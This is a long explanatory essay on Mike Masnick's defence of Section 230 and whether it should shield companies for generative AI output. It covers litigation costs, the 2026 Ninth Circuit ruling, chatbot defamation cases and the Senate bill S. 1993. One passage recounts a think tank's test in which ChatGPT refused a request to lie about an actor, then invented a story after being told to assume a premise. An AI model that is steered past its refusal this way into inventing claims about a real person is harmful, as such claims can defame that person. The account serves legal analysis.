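# Mike Masnick on Section 230 and liability for generative AI outputs

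## Section 230 and Masnick's case for limiting intermediaries' liability

Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, shields online services from liability for what other people say on them. If someone posts a libel about a neighbour on a discussion board, the neighbour can sue that person but will usually lose a case against the board. Lawyers call services like the board intermediaries because they host, pass on or organise other people's speech. A generative AI chatbot produces new text in reply to a user's prompt, so lawyers disagree about whether the company behind it is an intermediary or an author. Mike Masnick, an American writer on technology policy, thinks Section 230 should protect such companies too, and he campaigned against a Senate bill that would have denied them that protection.

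Masnick started the blog Techdirt in 1997 and still edits it. He also founded the Copia Institute, which USENIX, a computing association, describes as a Silicon Valley think tank. He has defended Section 230 for many years, and he has a stake in it. Bluesky, a social network that hosts its users' posts, announced in August 2024 that he had joined its board (Bluesky, 2024). Techdirt hosts readers' comments. *Understanding Section 230 & the Impact of Litigation on Small Providers* (Banker, 2022), written for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, lists the blog's owner, Floor64, among the small entities that have relied on the law.

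### The text and the material contribution test

Congress was reacting to court decisions that had punished services for moderating. In the best-known case, in 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's libel because Prodigy screened its message boards. A company that removed some offensive posts became liable for the ones it missed, so the safest course was to remove nothing.

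Subsection (c)(1) reverses that rule by forbidding courts to treat any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Because of the words "in part", two parties can both be content providers for the same post, and a service that helped to develop it has no protection for it. The protection also does not extend to some areas of law, including federal criminal law, intellectual property and certain sex-trafficking claims.

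The Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) restates the test that follows from this text. A defendant is protected if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the plaintiff's claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from another content provider. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, and its reading of Section 230 is more influential than most because so many internet companies have their headquarters there.

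Many disputes depend on whether the service helped create the content. Many courts decide this with the material contribution test, which the full Ninth Circuit set out in 2008 in a case about Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site. Under the test, a service becomes a content provider if it contributes materially to whatever makes the content unlawful. The court gave the example of a site editing a user's message that a named person did not steal a work of art. The site keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not", because that makes the message libelous. Roommates.com lost protection for a questionnaire that required users to state their sex and whether they had children, categories that housing law protects, but kept it for a comments box where users could write what they liked.

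### What a lawsuit costs

Masnick's argument depends more on when these suits end than on who wins them, so the order of events in a US civil suit matters. The estimates below come from *Section 230*, a 2019 cost report by the startup advocacy group Engine, which interviewed in-house lawyers and outside counsel about suits over users' speech.

| Stage | What happens | Engine's estimate of the defendant's cost |
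|---|---|---|
| Before the complaint | The plaintiff sends a demand letter; the company replies and must preserve relevant documents | Up to $3,000 or more for the reply |
| Motion to dismiss | The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the defendant would then be liable | $15,000 to $80,000 |
| Discovery | Each side obtains documents and testimony from the other | $100,000 to $500,000 or more |
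| Summary judgment | The judge decides without a trial because the facts that matter are not in dispute | $15,000 to $150,000 or more for an early motion; no separate figure for one after full discovery |
| Trial | A jury or judge decides the disputed facts | Six figures, according to the few lawyers who had gone that far |

These numbers are rough, and they come from Engine, which wants to keep Section 230. Most of its lawyers could only guess at the cost of discovery and trial. But costs very likely do jump if a motion to dismiss fails, because lawyers then start reading thousands of documents for discovery. US defendants also generally pay their own lawyers even when they win. A startup with a good defence may therefore settle because that costs less than winning in court.

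Section 230 is most useful at the motion to dismiss. If the complaint itself shows that a user wrote the offending post, the judge can end the case there. Engine concedes that a determined plaintiff can get around this, because courts nearly always allow an amended complaint, and the new version can allege that the company helped to develop the post.

### Masnick's general theory

Masnick summarized his theory in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). He argues that liability belongs to the party that broke the law, and that when speech is unlawful, that party is whoever created it rather than the host, which supplied a tool. Anyone injured by the speech can still sue the speaker.

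That principle alone would hardly need a special statute, since Masnick says that most suits against hosts eventually fail, on First Amendment or other grounds. He argues that Section 230 adds speed by ending weak cases before they become expensive. His favourite authority is Judge Alex Kozinski's opinion in the Roommates.com case, in which Kozinski warned that websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". The later history of that case supports Masnick's argument just as well, because Roommates.com lost Section 230 protection for its questionnaire, litigated for four more years and then won anyway.

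Masnick argues that the cost of litigation suppresses speech. A forum earns almost nothing from any single post, and defending one in court can cost tens of thousands of dollars, while deleting it is free. A threat of litigation will therefore often get a post removed, whether or not the complaint has merit. Banker makes the same argument and adds that some newspapers have closed their comments sections for fear of liability, citing an Australian ruling that made publishers liable for readers' comments. The argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives and individual cases. Nobody in this debate has a good measure of how much lawful speech a given increase in liability would remove.

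The burden also falls more heavily on small sites, since a hobbyist's forum cannot afford ten years of litigation as Meta can. Banker cites an estimate that liability costs, as a share of revenue, are ten times as high for businesses earning under $1 million as for those earning over $50 million, though that figure covers lawsuits of every kind. She also argues, drawing on a 2021 court brief by Masnick's Copia Institute, that small sites facing more legal risk would drop their interactive features and rely on the large social networks. If so, a law meant to discipline the largest companies could bring them more customers.

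In Banker's leading example, a test-preparation company sued Allnurses.com, a forum for nurses, in 2014 over posts in which students discussed the merits of the company's courses. The forum won under Section 230, but not until 2020 and after what it called "massive legal costs". The case shows that a suit can badly hurt a small site that ought to win, but also that Section 230 does not reliably provide the quick exit that Masnick regards as its whole point. Banker finds that small defendants did substantially better where they could use a state anti-SLAPP law, which lets a defendant challenge a suit over speech on public matters at the outset and recover its legal fees if it succeeds.

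### The ruling of 10 August 2026

In August 2026, it became harder for companies to escape lawsuits under Section 230. Thousands of plaintiffs, including state attorneys general and school districts, had sued Meta and other companies, alleging that their platforms encourage addictive behaviour and fail to protect young users. Meta asked the trial judge to dismiss many of the claims under Section 230. She barred some and let others go ahead, and Meta appealed at once.

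A defendant normally has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. The collateral order doctrine makes an exception for rulings that a later appeal could not put right. It covers government officials with qualified immunity, for example, because they have a right not to stand trial at all, which they would lose if they had to wait until after a trial to appeal. Meta argued that Section 230 gives it the same kind of right.

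In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen disagreed, writing for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit. She held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit, so Meta must wait until after judgment to appeal. Subsection (c)(1) makes certain conduct lawful, and a later appeal can still vindicate a defendant whose conduct was lawful. Meta's best textual argument came from subsection (e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought" and no liability imposed under a state law that conflicts with Section 230. Meta argued that the first phrase should add something to the second, namely freedom from being sued. Nguyen answered that "cause of action" might refer to suits for injunctions and "liability" to orders by state agencies, or that Congress might simply have repeated itself to be safe. She also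 thought the sentence an unlikely place for Congress to create such a rare protection, because it entered the bill late, among changes that the conference report called "minor modifications". She added that Congress is explicit when it wants an immunity from suit, as in an antitrust statute that specifically mentions the burden of discovery and trial.

The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have decided the question, reached the same result in 2016. The Ninth Circuit admitted that its earlier opinions had sometimes used the phrase "immunity from suit", but it found the usage loose and not binding because the outcomes of those cases had not depended on it.

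Masnick replies that a right to escape litigation is worth little if a company can assert it on appeal only after going through the litigation. On the history, he follows Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a book on Section 230 and maintains that the conference committee added the sentence in (e)(3) precisely to block lawsuits. He also quotes a Fourth Circuit opinion describing Section 230 as an immunity from suit that courts should apply at the first logical point in a case. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF's strongest point is a sentence from the Roommates.com decision, in which the full Ninth Circuit said that the law must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from ultimate liability. Nguyen cites that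 decision several times but never addresses this sentence.

The objection has some force as a reading of the statute, but it overstates the consequences. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the first stage, and appeals courts still uphold those dismissals, although Masnick's headline describes the court as removing the part of Section 230 that mattered. The Ninth Circuit upheld a dismissal in October 2026, when it rejected a Canadian news site's claim over a cancelled account, as reported in Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*. It did so again in November for one of the claims in the *Doe* case. Defendants have lost something smaller, an automatic right to appeal immediately when the judge refuses to dismiss, and Techdirt concedes that no court had squarely recognised such a right for Section 230. A judge can also still permit an early appeal, as one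 did without being asked in the Northern District of California's *In re Apple Inc. App Store* (2022), a case about casino-style games. In the litigation that led to this appeal, the judge refused Meta permission to appeal an earlier order, and Meta did not seek permission for the orders now under appeal.

Early appeals also have drawbacks. EPIC, a privacy group that backed the plaintiffs, points out that if parties could appeal every ruling separately, they could prolong a case indefinitely and make it more expensive for everyone. That would help a rich defendant against a poor plaintiff.

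Masnick says the companies could still seek a rehearing before the full Ninth Circuit or petition the Supreme Court, but he is not hopeful about either. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that either court had taken up the ruling.

### Victims without a remedy

A more basic criticism is that Section 230 can leave people hurt by the speech with no claim against the one party that had both the means to prevent the harm and the money to pay for it. The podcaster Brian Reed made this argument in 2025, in a passage that Masnick quotes in Techdirt's *Before Advocating To Repeal Section 230, It Helps To First Understand* (2025). Relatives of ten victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting won more than a billion dollars from the company of Alex Jones, the broadcaster who had spread the lie that the shooting was a hoax. Jones filed for bankruptcy and had so far avoided paying. YouTube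 had carried his show and earned money from the 1.6 billion views his channel had drawn by 2018, but the families cannot sue YouTube for defamation.

Masnick first objects that the Jones case is so extraordinary and painful that it obscures the trade-offs. He points out that the verdict was huge largely because Jones defaulted, after ignoring court orders and barely contesting the case. His general answer is that the speaker should be liable, and the families were able to sue Jones himself. He argues that most suits against hosts would fail even without Section 230, so repeal would bring years of expensive litigation and the removal of much lawful speech, with little compensation.

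Jones's default helps explain the size of the judgment, but it does not get the families paid. Even if most suits against hosts would fail without Section 230, some would succeed, and the critics have those plaintiffs in mind. The plaintiff in *Doe* brought a sex-trafficking claim against Meta, arguing among other things that it had not taken reasonable steps against traffickers on Instagram. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim because Congress meant to excuse a failure to review every user's profile. No court will now decide whether she would have won at trial. Early dismissal also keeps evidence hidden. Earl (2025) argues in *Up in Smoke* that discovery can reveal the large technology companies' secrets, and takes the litigation against the tobacco industry as his model.

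Masnick is in effect proposing that some people with good claims go uncompensated so that hosts will leave up lawful speech they would otherwise delete. This tradeoff is easier to defend when a court can reach the speaker than when the speaker is anonymous, abroad or bankrupt. It also assumes that someone other than the service is the speaker. The Sandy Hook families could at least sue Jones, but when a chatbot produces the answer, the parties dispute whether anyone but the company made it.

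## Why Masnick thinks Section 230 should cover AI output

In early 2023, the technology policy scholar Matt Perault published an article in Lawfare called "Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT". He argued that a chatbot helps to create its answers, so the company behind it is an information content provider and the statute does not protect it. Senator Ron Wyden and the former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, took the same view. Cox told The Washington Post that a protected service "must not have contributed to the creation or development" of the disputed content, so the law would not cover what ChatGPT creates.

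Jess Miers disagreed with all three in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). At the time, she worked for Chamber of Progress, the trade group that published Banker's paper, and she had earlier worked for Google and Twitter. A reader complained in the comments that Techdirt had not disclosed this. Three months later, in Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* (2023), Masnick wrote that he found her argument convincing, and he built his own on it.

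Like Miers, Perault feared that AI companies without a liability shield would restrict their products and censor lawful speech, and that small firms would suffer most. He wanted Congress to extend some protection to AI companies, whereas Miers thought the 1996 text already protected them. Masnick shares their policy concerns and agrees with Miers about the text.

### From search snippets to chatbots

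Miers began with search engines. Google's software selects the short extract shown under each search result. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued because one of these extracts ran his name together with an unrelated child-indecency case from the same list of court decisions. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only reproduced text from someone else's page. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a federal court in New Jersey applied the same protection to autocomplete, which suggests search terms as a user types. The court reasoned that a suggestion linking the plaintiff's name with crime showed only that other websites and users had made the connection. Miers also cited *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit restated the material contribution test.

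She argued that ChatGPT belongs with these tools because it produces nothing until a user writes a prompt, and it draws its answers from text that other people put on the web. She compared it to the blank comments box on Roommates.com. She accepted that a company would probably lose protection if it programmed a particular unlawful answer into the chatbot.

In his Techdirt article, Masnick asks where the line is between Google and a chatbot. He says both scrape a great deal of content and respond to a user's request, Google with a summary and the chatbot with whatever the user asks for. The statute gives his argument some support, because its definition of protected services covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Justice Neil Gorsuch used almost the same words at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 to suggest the opposite conclusion, that an AI system that generates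 poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and digesting. He was thinking aloud, and the court did not rule on the point.

Masnick also argues that there would still be someone to sue if the law protected the tool. A person writes the prompt, and a person decides whether to spread the answer, so the law can hold either of them responsible. This argument works well for deliberate misuse. If someone has a chatbot write a false accusation against a neighbour and then posts it, that person has both supplied the lie and published it. The company's role is more like that of an editor who corrects the spelling in a libel than one who makes a statement libellous by deleting the word "not".

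His warning that it would be too risky to let AI tools write fiction without Section 230 is less convincing. A defamation claim requires a statement that readers would take as fact about a real person, and an obviously invented story rarely contains one.

### A lawsuit over an automated summary

Masnick's main example is a person who searches Google, finds an automated summary that seems defamatory, and sues. With Section 230, Google files a fairly simple motion and the judge dismisses the case. Without it, Google can still argue that an algorithm could not have known the statement was false, since US defamation law generally requires some fault on the defendant's part. But that argument depends on evidence about the system and what the company knew, so the case may go through discovery to summary judgment or even trial. Masnick expects Google to win either way, but he worries that a startup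 may not be able to afford the legal costs of winning, as Google can. The contrast between litigating with and without Section 230 is a little weaker since the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on immediate appeals.

In the same article, Masnick discussed *Walters v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit closest to his example. In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real complaint by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely described the complaint as a suit against Mark Walters, a radio host, for "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation, the ABA Journal reported. Riehl did not publish the answer, but Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. Masnick asked where the harm was, since the only person who had seen the answer seemed to have recognised it as false.

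OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit, but Judge Tracie Cason denied the motion in January 2024 in a single page with little explanation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. The parties went on to depositions and expert evidence, and OpenAI won summary judgment on 19 May 2025, nearly two years after Walters sued.

Cason gave several reasons, each enough to end the case. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned him about errors (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). She also found neither negligence nor "actual malice", the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure such as Walters must prove. OpenAI's expert had described the company's efforts to reduce invented answers, and Walters offered nothing to rebut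 him (Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Finally, Walters had admitted at his deposition that the answer did him no damage (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025).

OpenAI relied on ordinary defamation law, so Section 230 did not contribute to this result. The company told the court that the outcome would be the same "if it involved a newspaper, book, or blog", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

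*Walters* supports Masnick's point about the cost of litigation. The claim involved no damage, yet it survived the first stage and occupied OpenAI's lawyers for two years. The case does not show that Section 230 would have ended it sooner, because OpenAI does not seem to have raised that defence. A defendant with a strong Section 230 defence would normally raise it at once. OpenAI's lawyers may have doubted that it would work, or feared setting a bad precedent for the company.

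Masnick's assumption that the company lacks knowledge also becomes weaker once someone complains, because a company that has been warned will find it harder to argue that it could not have known. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over AI answers that falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other crimes. He alleges that he alerted Google publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 and wrote to it twice in the summer of 2025, but false answers kept appearing. The judge refused to dismiss the case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck failed to allege damages, publication to a third party or actual malice, but it did not invoke Section 230. Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so the ruling is a poor guide to whether he will.

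### Falsehoods that nobody supplied

The most serious objection to Masnick's reading is that Section 230's wording covers content supplied by another provider, and when a chatbot invents an accusation, there may be no such provider. Riehl had asked for a summary of a complaint that did not accuse Walters of stealing anything.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain how this happens. A language model predicts which words are likely to come next and generally does not copy from a particular document. One version of ChatGPT falsely claimed that Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. This likely happened because he has written academic articles about trade secrets, and the model associated his name with the subject. The model was trained on other people's writing, but the accusation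 probably did not appear in it.

The same paper places AI systems on a spectrum. A system that only quotes existing pages resembles a search engine and will usually keep its protection. Such a system can still give wrong answers. One answered a question about what to do during a seizure with text from the "Do Not Do This" part of a medical website. A system that retrieves pages and paraphrases them, as AI search summaries do, is harder to classify because it can add claims that none of the pages contains. A chatbot that writes freely from its training has the weakest claim to protection.

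This suggests an answer to Masnick's question about where to draw the line. The company has passed on someone else's information if a user or a source supplied the harmful claim, but it has helped to create the claim if the software added it, as the software clearly does when it invents a crime. Some cases will be difficult, especially summaries that slightly distort a source. *O'Kroley* is difficult too, because Google's choice of extract created the false impression. But judges have drawn similar lines since the Roommates.com decision.

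Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that supports Section 230 for ordinary platforms, reaches the same conclusion in *Sorry Sydney* from the words "in part" in the statute. The group argues that, at most, the people who wrote the training text, the AI company and the user create the answer together, and that a co-creator has no protection. It adds that someone who hears a defamatory claim on YouTube and repeats it in a new video is responsible for that video, and it sees no reason to treat an AI company differently.

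In the comments under her Techdirt article, Miers conceded that the remixing argument was not the strongest and put more weight on the user, whose query she regarded as the original content. That is a good answer when the user asks for a lie, but it does not help with Riehl, who asked an honest question and got a false accusation.

She has since changed her mind about the statute. In *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, Brown (2026) quotes her, now a law professor at the University of Akron, arguing that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, which makes the developers at least partial creators of the output and puts them outside Section 230. She favours a new immunity designed for generative AI, and thinks it hard to justify liability where a company took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them. Masnick has therefore lost the main legal ally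 his 2023 article relied on, though she still shares much of his concern about policy.

Masnick's reply that a human is always responsible somewhere fails in the same cases. An employer might ask a chatbot about a job applicant, believe a false answer about a criminal record and quietly hire someone else. The employer neither asked for the lie nor published it. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Brown also quotes, warned that immunity for AI companies would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Masnick's own principle is that the creator of the speech should be liable, and in this example the creator is either the AI company or nobody.

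The policy argument for some form of protection is stronger than the comparison with search snippets. Henderson and colleagues point out that companies hire people to write example answers, which train a chatbot to behave more safely. The more a company does this, the more the output looks like its own speech and the weaker its claim to Section 230 protection. This is close to Prodigy's position before Section 230. Even so, the paper recommends neither broad immunity nor broad liability.

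The other part of the policy case concerns startups. In *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, Cistulli argues that removing protection would burden them disproportionately, and proposes duties that vary with a company's size and the risk its system poses. Public Knowledge replies that national restaurant chains can defend a food-poisoning suit more easily than a small restaurant, and that this is no reason to let small restaurants poison people. I think the reply goes too far if it means litigation costs never matter, but it does explain why we can't decide who should pay for an injury by a company's size alone.

 

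By 2025 Masnick himself was framing the question more broadly. Techdirt's *Otherwise Objectionable*, the page for an episode of his podcast, asks how the principles behind Section 230 should guide AI regulation. Someone can accept those principles and still conclude that the text of the 1996 law does not cover what a chatbot makes up.

### What courts had decided by late 2026

No US appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still called it an issue of first impression in *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. The closest rulings come from trial courts, and the most relevant one went against Masnick's position.

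In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over Facebook advertisements for a pump-and-dump scheme, in which scammers talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates further text and images from an advertiser's message. In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' "inspiration", but on the facts alleged he considered the language "still the creation of Meta". *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, contrasts this with *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread similar scam advertisements. Seeborg dismissed that case under Section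 230 on the same day.

*Bouck* is in one way worse for Masnick than *Walters*. The people who wrote the prompts were dishonest, the kind of human wrongdoers he has in mind, but the judge still treated the added text as Meta's.

The investors still lost. In June Seeborg held that if Meta had helped to write the false advertisements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a 1998 federal statute barred them from bringing it under state law. Eric Goldman's blog describes this as a familiar pattern, in which plaintiffs get past Section 230 but fail on other grounds. That fits Masnick's view that most such suits fail eventually. But Meta won its second motion to dismiss less than three months after losing the first, so the failure of its Section 230 defence did not lead to years of litigation.

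In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), another northern California case that Crowell & Moring discuss, the court held that the platform did not lose its Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate what users post. But courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the motion to dismiss stage when a plaintiff challenges what an AI generated, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

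A German court has decided a case very similar to his search example. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to subscription scams. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued an interim injunction against repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court reasoned that the overviews used their own words, that they contained claims found in no source, and that treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy.

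According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court distinguished the overviews from traditional results, which list sources with direct quotations. It also rejected Google's argument that users can check the sources themselves. Google said it would appeal.

The ruling has no authority in the United States, and the court applied German law, which has no Section 230. The court also ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, a much smaller burden than paying damages. But the judges found a workable way to distinguish a search result from a generated summary, which Masnick doubted anyone could do.

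In his Techdirt article *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), Glyn Moody was more concerned about the consequences. Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany and keep its search engine running, but generated answers are usually a chatbot company's whole service. Moody thought some of these companies might withdraw from any country whose courts ruled as the Munich court did.

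## His case against the Senate bill to exclude generative AI

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, tried to settle how the 1996 law applies to chatbots by amending it with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993). Masnick attacked the bill that month and again in December, when Hawley tried to rush it through the Senate.

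### The text of S. 1993

The U.S. Senate bill *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* has two operative clauses. The first would stop a service from relying on Section 230 when "the conduct underlying the claim or charge involves the use or provision" of generative AI "by the interactive computer service". The second defines generative AI as any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from "prompts or other forms of data provided by a person".

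Lawyers at the firm Proskauer explained that the bill would remove the publisher protection in subsection (c)(1) of Section 230 but keep subsection (c)(2)(A), which protects a service that removes material in good faith because it finds the material objectionable. A social network that used AI to delete posts would still have a defence against users who sued over the deletions.

The sponsors presented the bill as a lesson learned from social media. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), an announcement from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Hawley warned against repeating "the same mistakes with generative AI" and said that victims "deserve their day in court". Blumenthal wanted AI companies to "take responsibility for business decisions as they're developing products". Their main example was deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people saying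 or doing things they never said or did.

The bill would have removed a defence without creating any new right to sue. A plaintiff would still have had to prove libel, negligence or some other wrong, though the bill's opponents sometimes wrote as if a company without Section 230 would automatically be liable.

### Autocomplete, grammar checkers and AI moderation

Masnick's fullest criticism is a Techdirt article from early December 2023, which the legal news site Above the Law republished. He begins with the bill's definition of generative AI, which he thinks probably covers autocomplete and arguably covers spelling and grammar checkers. Masnick's Copia Institute and other signatories took the same view in a letter that the think tank TechFreedom organised against the bill. The copy published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed, mentions autocorrect as well.

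He is right about some of these tools. A grammar checker that rewrites a paragraph generates new text from what a person typed, but a spellchecker that swaps in a word from the dictionary hardly produces anything "novel". Read literally, the definition is also too narrow. It joins its list of media with "and", so it would cover only systems that can produce all of them, which would leave out a chatbot that only writes. A judge would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the bill's purpose.

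Masnick's second objection is that the exception would strip Section 230 "from any company that offers AI in its products", which would soon mean nearly every internet company. The bill's text is narrower, since the exception applies only when the AI is involved in the conduct that the plaintiff is suing over. Suppose a restaurant review site offers a chatbot that helps people choose where to eat. If a customer writes a false review without the chatbot's help, the site keeps its protection for that review.

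But the exception covers companies of any size, including those outside the AI industry. Proskauer's lawyers noticed that the sponsors' announcement referred to "AI companies," while the bill could apply to any service with generative AI built in. They suspected the drafters had not intended this.

Content moderation is a harder case for the bill's defenders. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at TechFreedom, pointed out that services increasingly moderate and recommend posts with tools that would meet the bill's definition of generative AI. It depends on what a system can do, so a language model counts even if a network uses it only to sort posts into acceptable and unacceptable. If the model missed a libel, subsection (c)(2)(A) would not protect the network, because it covers taking posts down but not leaving them up. The victim could argue that leaving the post up involved the use of generative AI. If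 that argument succeeded, a network that screened posts with AI would be worse off than one that did not screen at all. Congress passed Section 230 after the Prodigy case to remove that incentive not to screen. A court might answer that the victim is suing over the post's publication, not the screening, but the bill's wording leaves the question open.

### A libel on Facebook with an AI image

In Masnick's best-known example, someone publishes a defamatory post on Facebook and includes an unrelated AI-generated image. He argues that Meta would lose its Section 230 protection because of the image, so the victim could sue Meta. Anyone could then get a website into legal trouble by adding an AI-generated image to a defamatory post.

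The opening conditions of the exception are easy to meet, since Meta provides an interactive computer service and libel is a claim under state law. But the exception also requires that the AI be used or provided "by the interactive computer service". Masnick attributes the loss of protection to the use of generative AI "in the post". That reading is wrong if the user made the picture with another company's tool and uploaded it, because Meta then neither used nor provided the AI.

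If the user made the picture with Meta's own image generator, Meta provided the AI, and the victim must then show that "the conduct underlying the claim" involved that AI. The victim is suing over the false words, which are unrelated to the picture, so the natural reading of the bill still protects Meta. The victim could reply that Meta published the words and picture as a single post, and that "involves" is a loose word. That argument is weak, but a judge would have to address it.

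Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Facebook post | Meta's protection under S. 1993 | Meta's protection under the material contribution test |
|---|---|---|
| A user's libel with an unrelated picture from another company's AI | Kept | Kept |
| A user's libel with an unrelated picture from Meta's AI | Probably kept, but open to argument | Kept |
| A user's libel after Meta's AI has corrected the spelling | Probably lost | Kept |
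| A harmless message to which Meta's AI adds a false accusation | Lost | Probably lost, on the reasoning in *Bouck* |

The spelling correction example shows the bill's flaw better than Masnick's picture example does. Under the Roommates.com decision, a site can correct spelling without losing its protection, but under S. 1993 the only test would be whether the conduct "involves" the service's AI. TechFreedom's letter, which Masnick quotes at length in Techdirt's *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill*, gives a similar example, in which a musician writes libellous lyrics and uses a platform's AI tool to synthesise the singing. The toolmaker contributed nothing to the lie, but it could still be sued without Section 230 protection.

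The signatories then claimed that the toolmaker could lose its protection even if its AI had not produced the vocals, simply because the tool was capable of producing them. This goes too far because it confuses the bill's two clauses. A system's capability determines whether it counts as generative AI, but the exception also requires the AI to be involved in the conduct.

Masnick's fallback argument does not depend on his broad reading. He says plaintiffs would "at the very least" allege some AI involvement to avoid an early dismissal. An outsider usually cannot tell whether Facebook's software reworded a caption or a language model helped to promote a post. A plaintiff could still allege either, and a court would not decide whether the allegation was true when ruling on a motion to dismiss. US courts do require enough factual detail to make an allegation plausible, so a bare guess should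 fail. Plaintiffs can already allege that a service helped to develop a post, but "involves" is much easier to satisfy than material contribution, so more of these cases would probably survive the first stage. This is a good reason to oppose the bill for someone who values Section 230 mainly because it ends cases early.

### Users who ask for a lie

Masnick also used an example from R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, describing it as a deliberate effort that convinced ChatGPT to defame the actor Tony Danza. The experiment was milder than he described. ChatGPT refused a request for a harmful lie about Danza. When the user told it to assume that Danza hates puppies and make up a reason, it invented a rare allergy and said the story was entirely fictional. R Street observed that a user could cut the disclaimers and publish the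 rest as fact.

R Street concluded that OpenAI would be liable for this and that AI companies "could not operate at all" under the bill, but neither conclusion follows. Danza would still have to prove libel, and a claim over a story labelled as fiction would almost certainly fail, as Walters's claim did without Section 230. The example does support the more modest point that the user is the main wrongdoer and a plaintiff might sue OpenAI anyway because it has more money.

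TechFreedom's letter contains a cleverer version of this argument. Section 230 protects both providers and users of online services, but S. 1993 would remove the protection only from providers. The signatories argued that someone could manipulate ChatGPT into writing a libel, repost it and be immune, while OpenAI faced the lawsuit. Masnick called this "a really important point" and said that this outcome reversed basic ideas of liability.

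It would if the reading were correct, but the reading is probably wrong. Section 230 protects users only for information that *another* content provider supplied. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a libel is at least partly responsible for it, and so is also a content provider. Masnick should find this hard to dispute, because he argues for protecting AI companies on the ground that the person who writes the prompt is responsible for the result. The argument works better for someone who innocently shares an AI-generated libel. That person might well be protected, but Section 230 already protects people who share libels written by other humans.

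### State law

Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it. Because S. 1993 would have allowed claims under "Federal or State law", Masnick warned of a "massive state law loophole" that politicians could use to punish companies they disliked. Cohn's examples were state laws against LGBTQ and abortion content.

The bill had to allow some state claims, because libel, negligence and most claims over defective products fall under state law. A bill limited to federal claims would have done very little for the victims its sponsors had in mind. Masnick's objection is fairer when it concerns new statutes, since the exception would have allowed claims under a new state law written to suppress unpopular speech as readily as claims for libel. The First Amendment would still block many such laws, though a small company might not be able to afford the litigation. The exception also covered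 criminal charges, which in practice would have added state prosecutions, since Section 230 has never limited federal ones.

### Whether the bill was unnecessary

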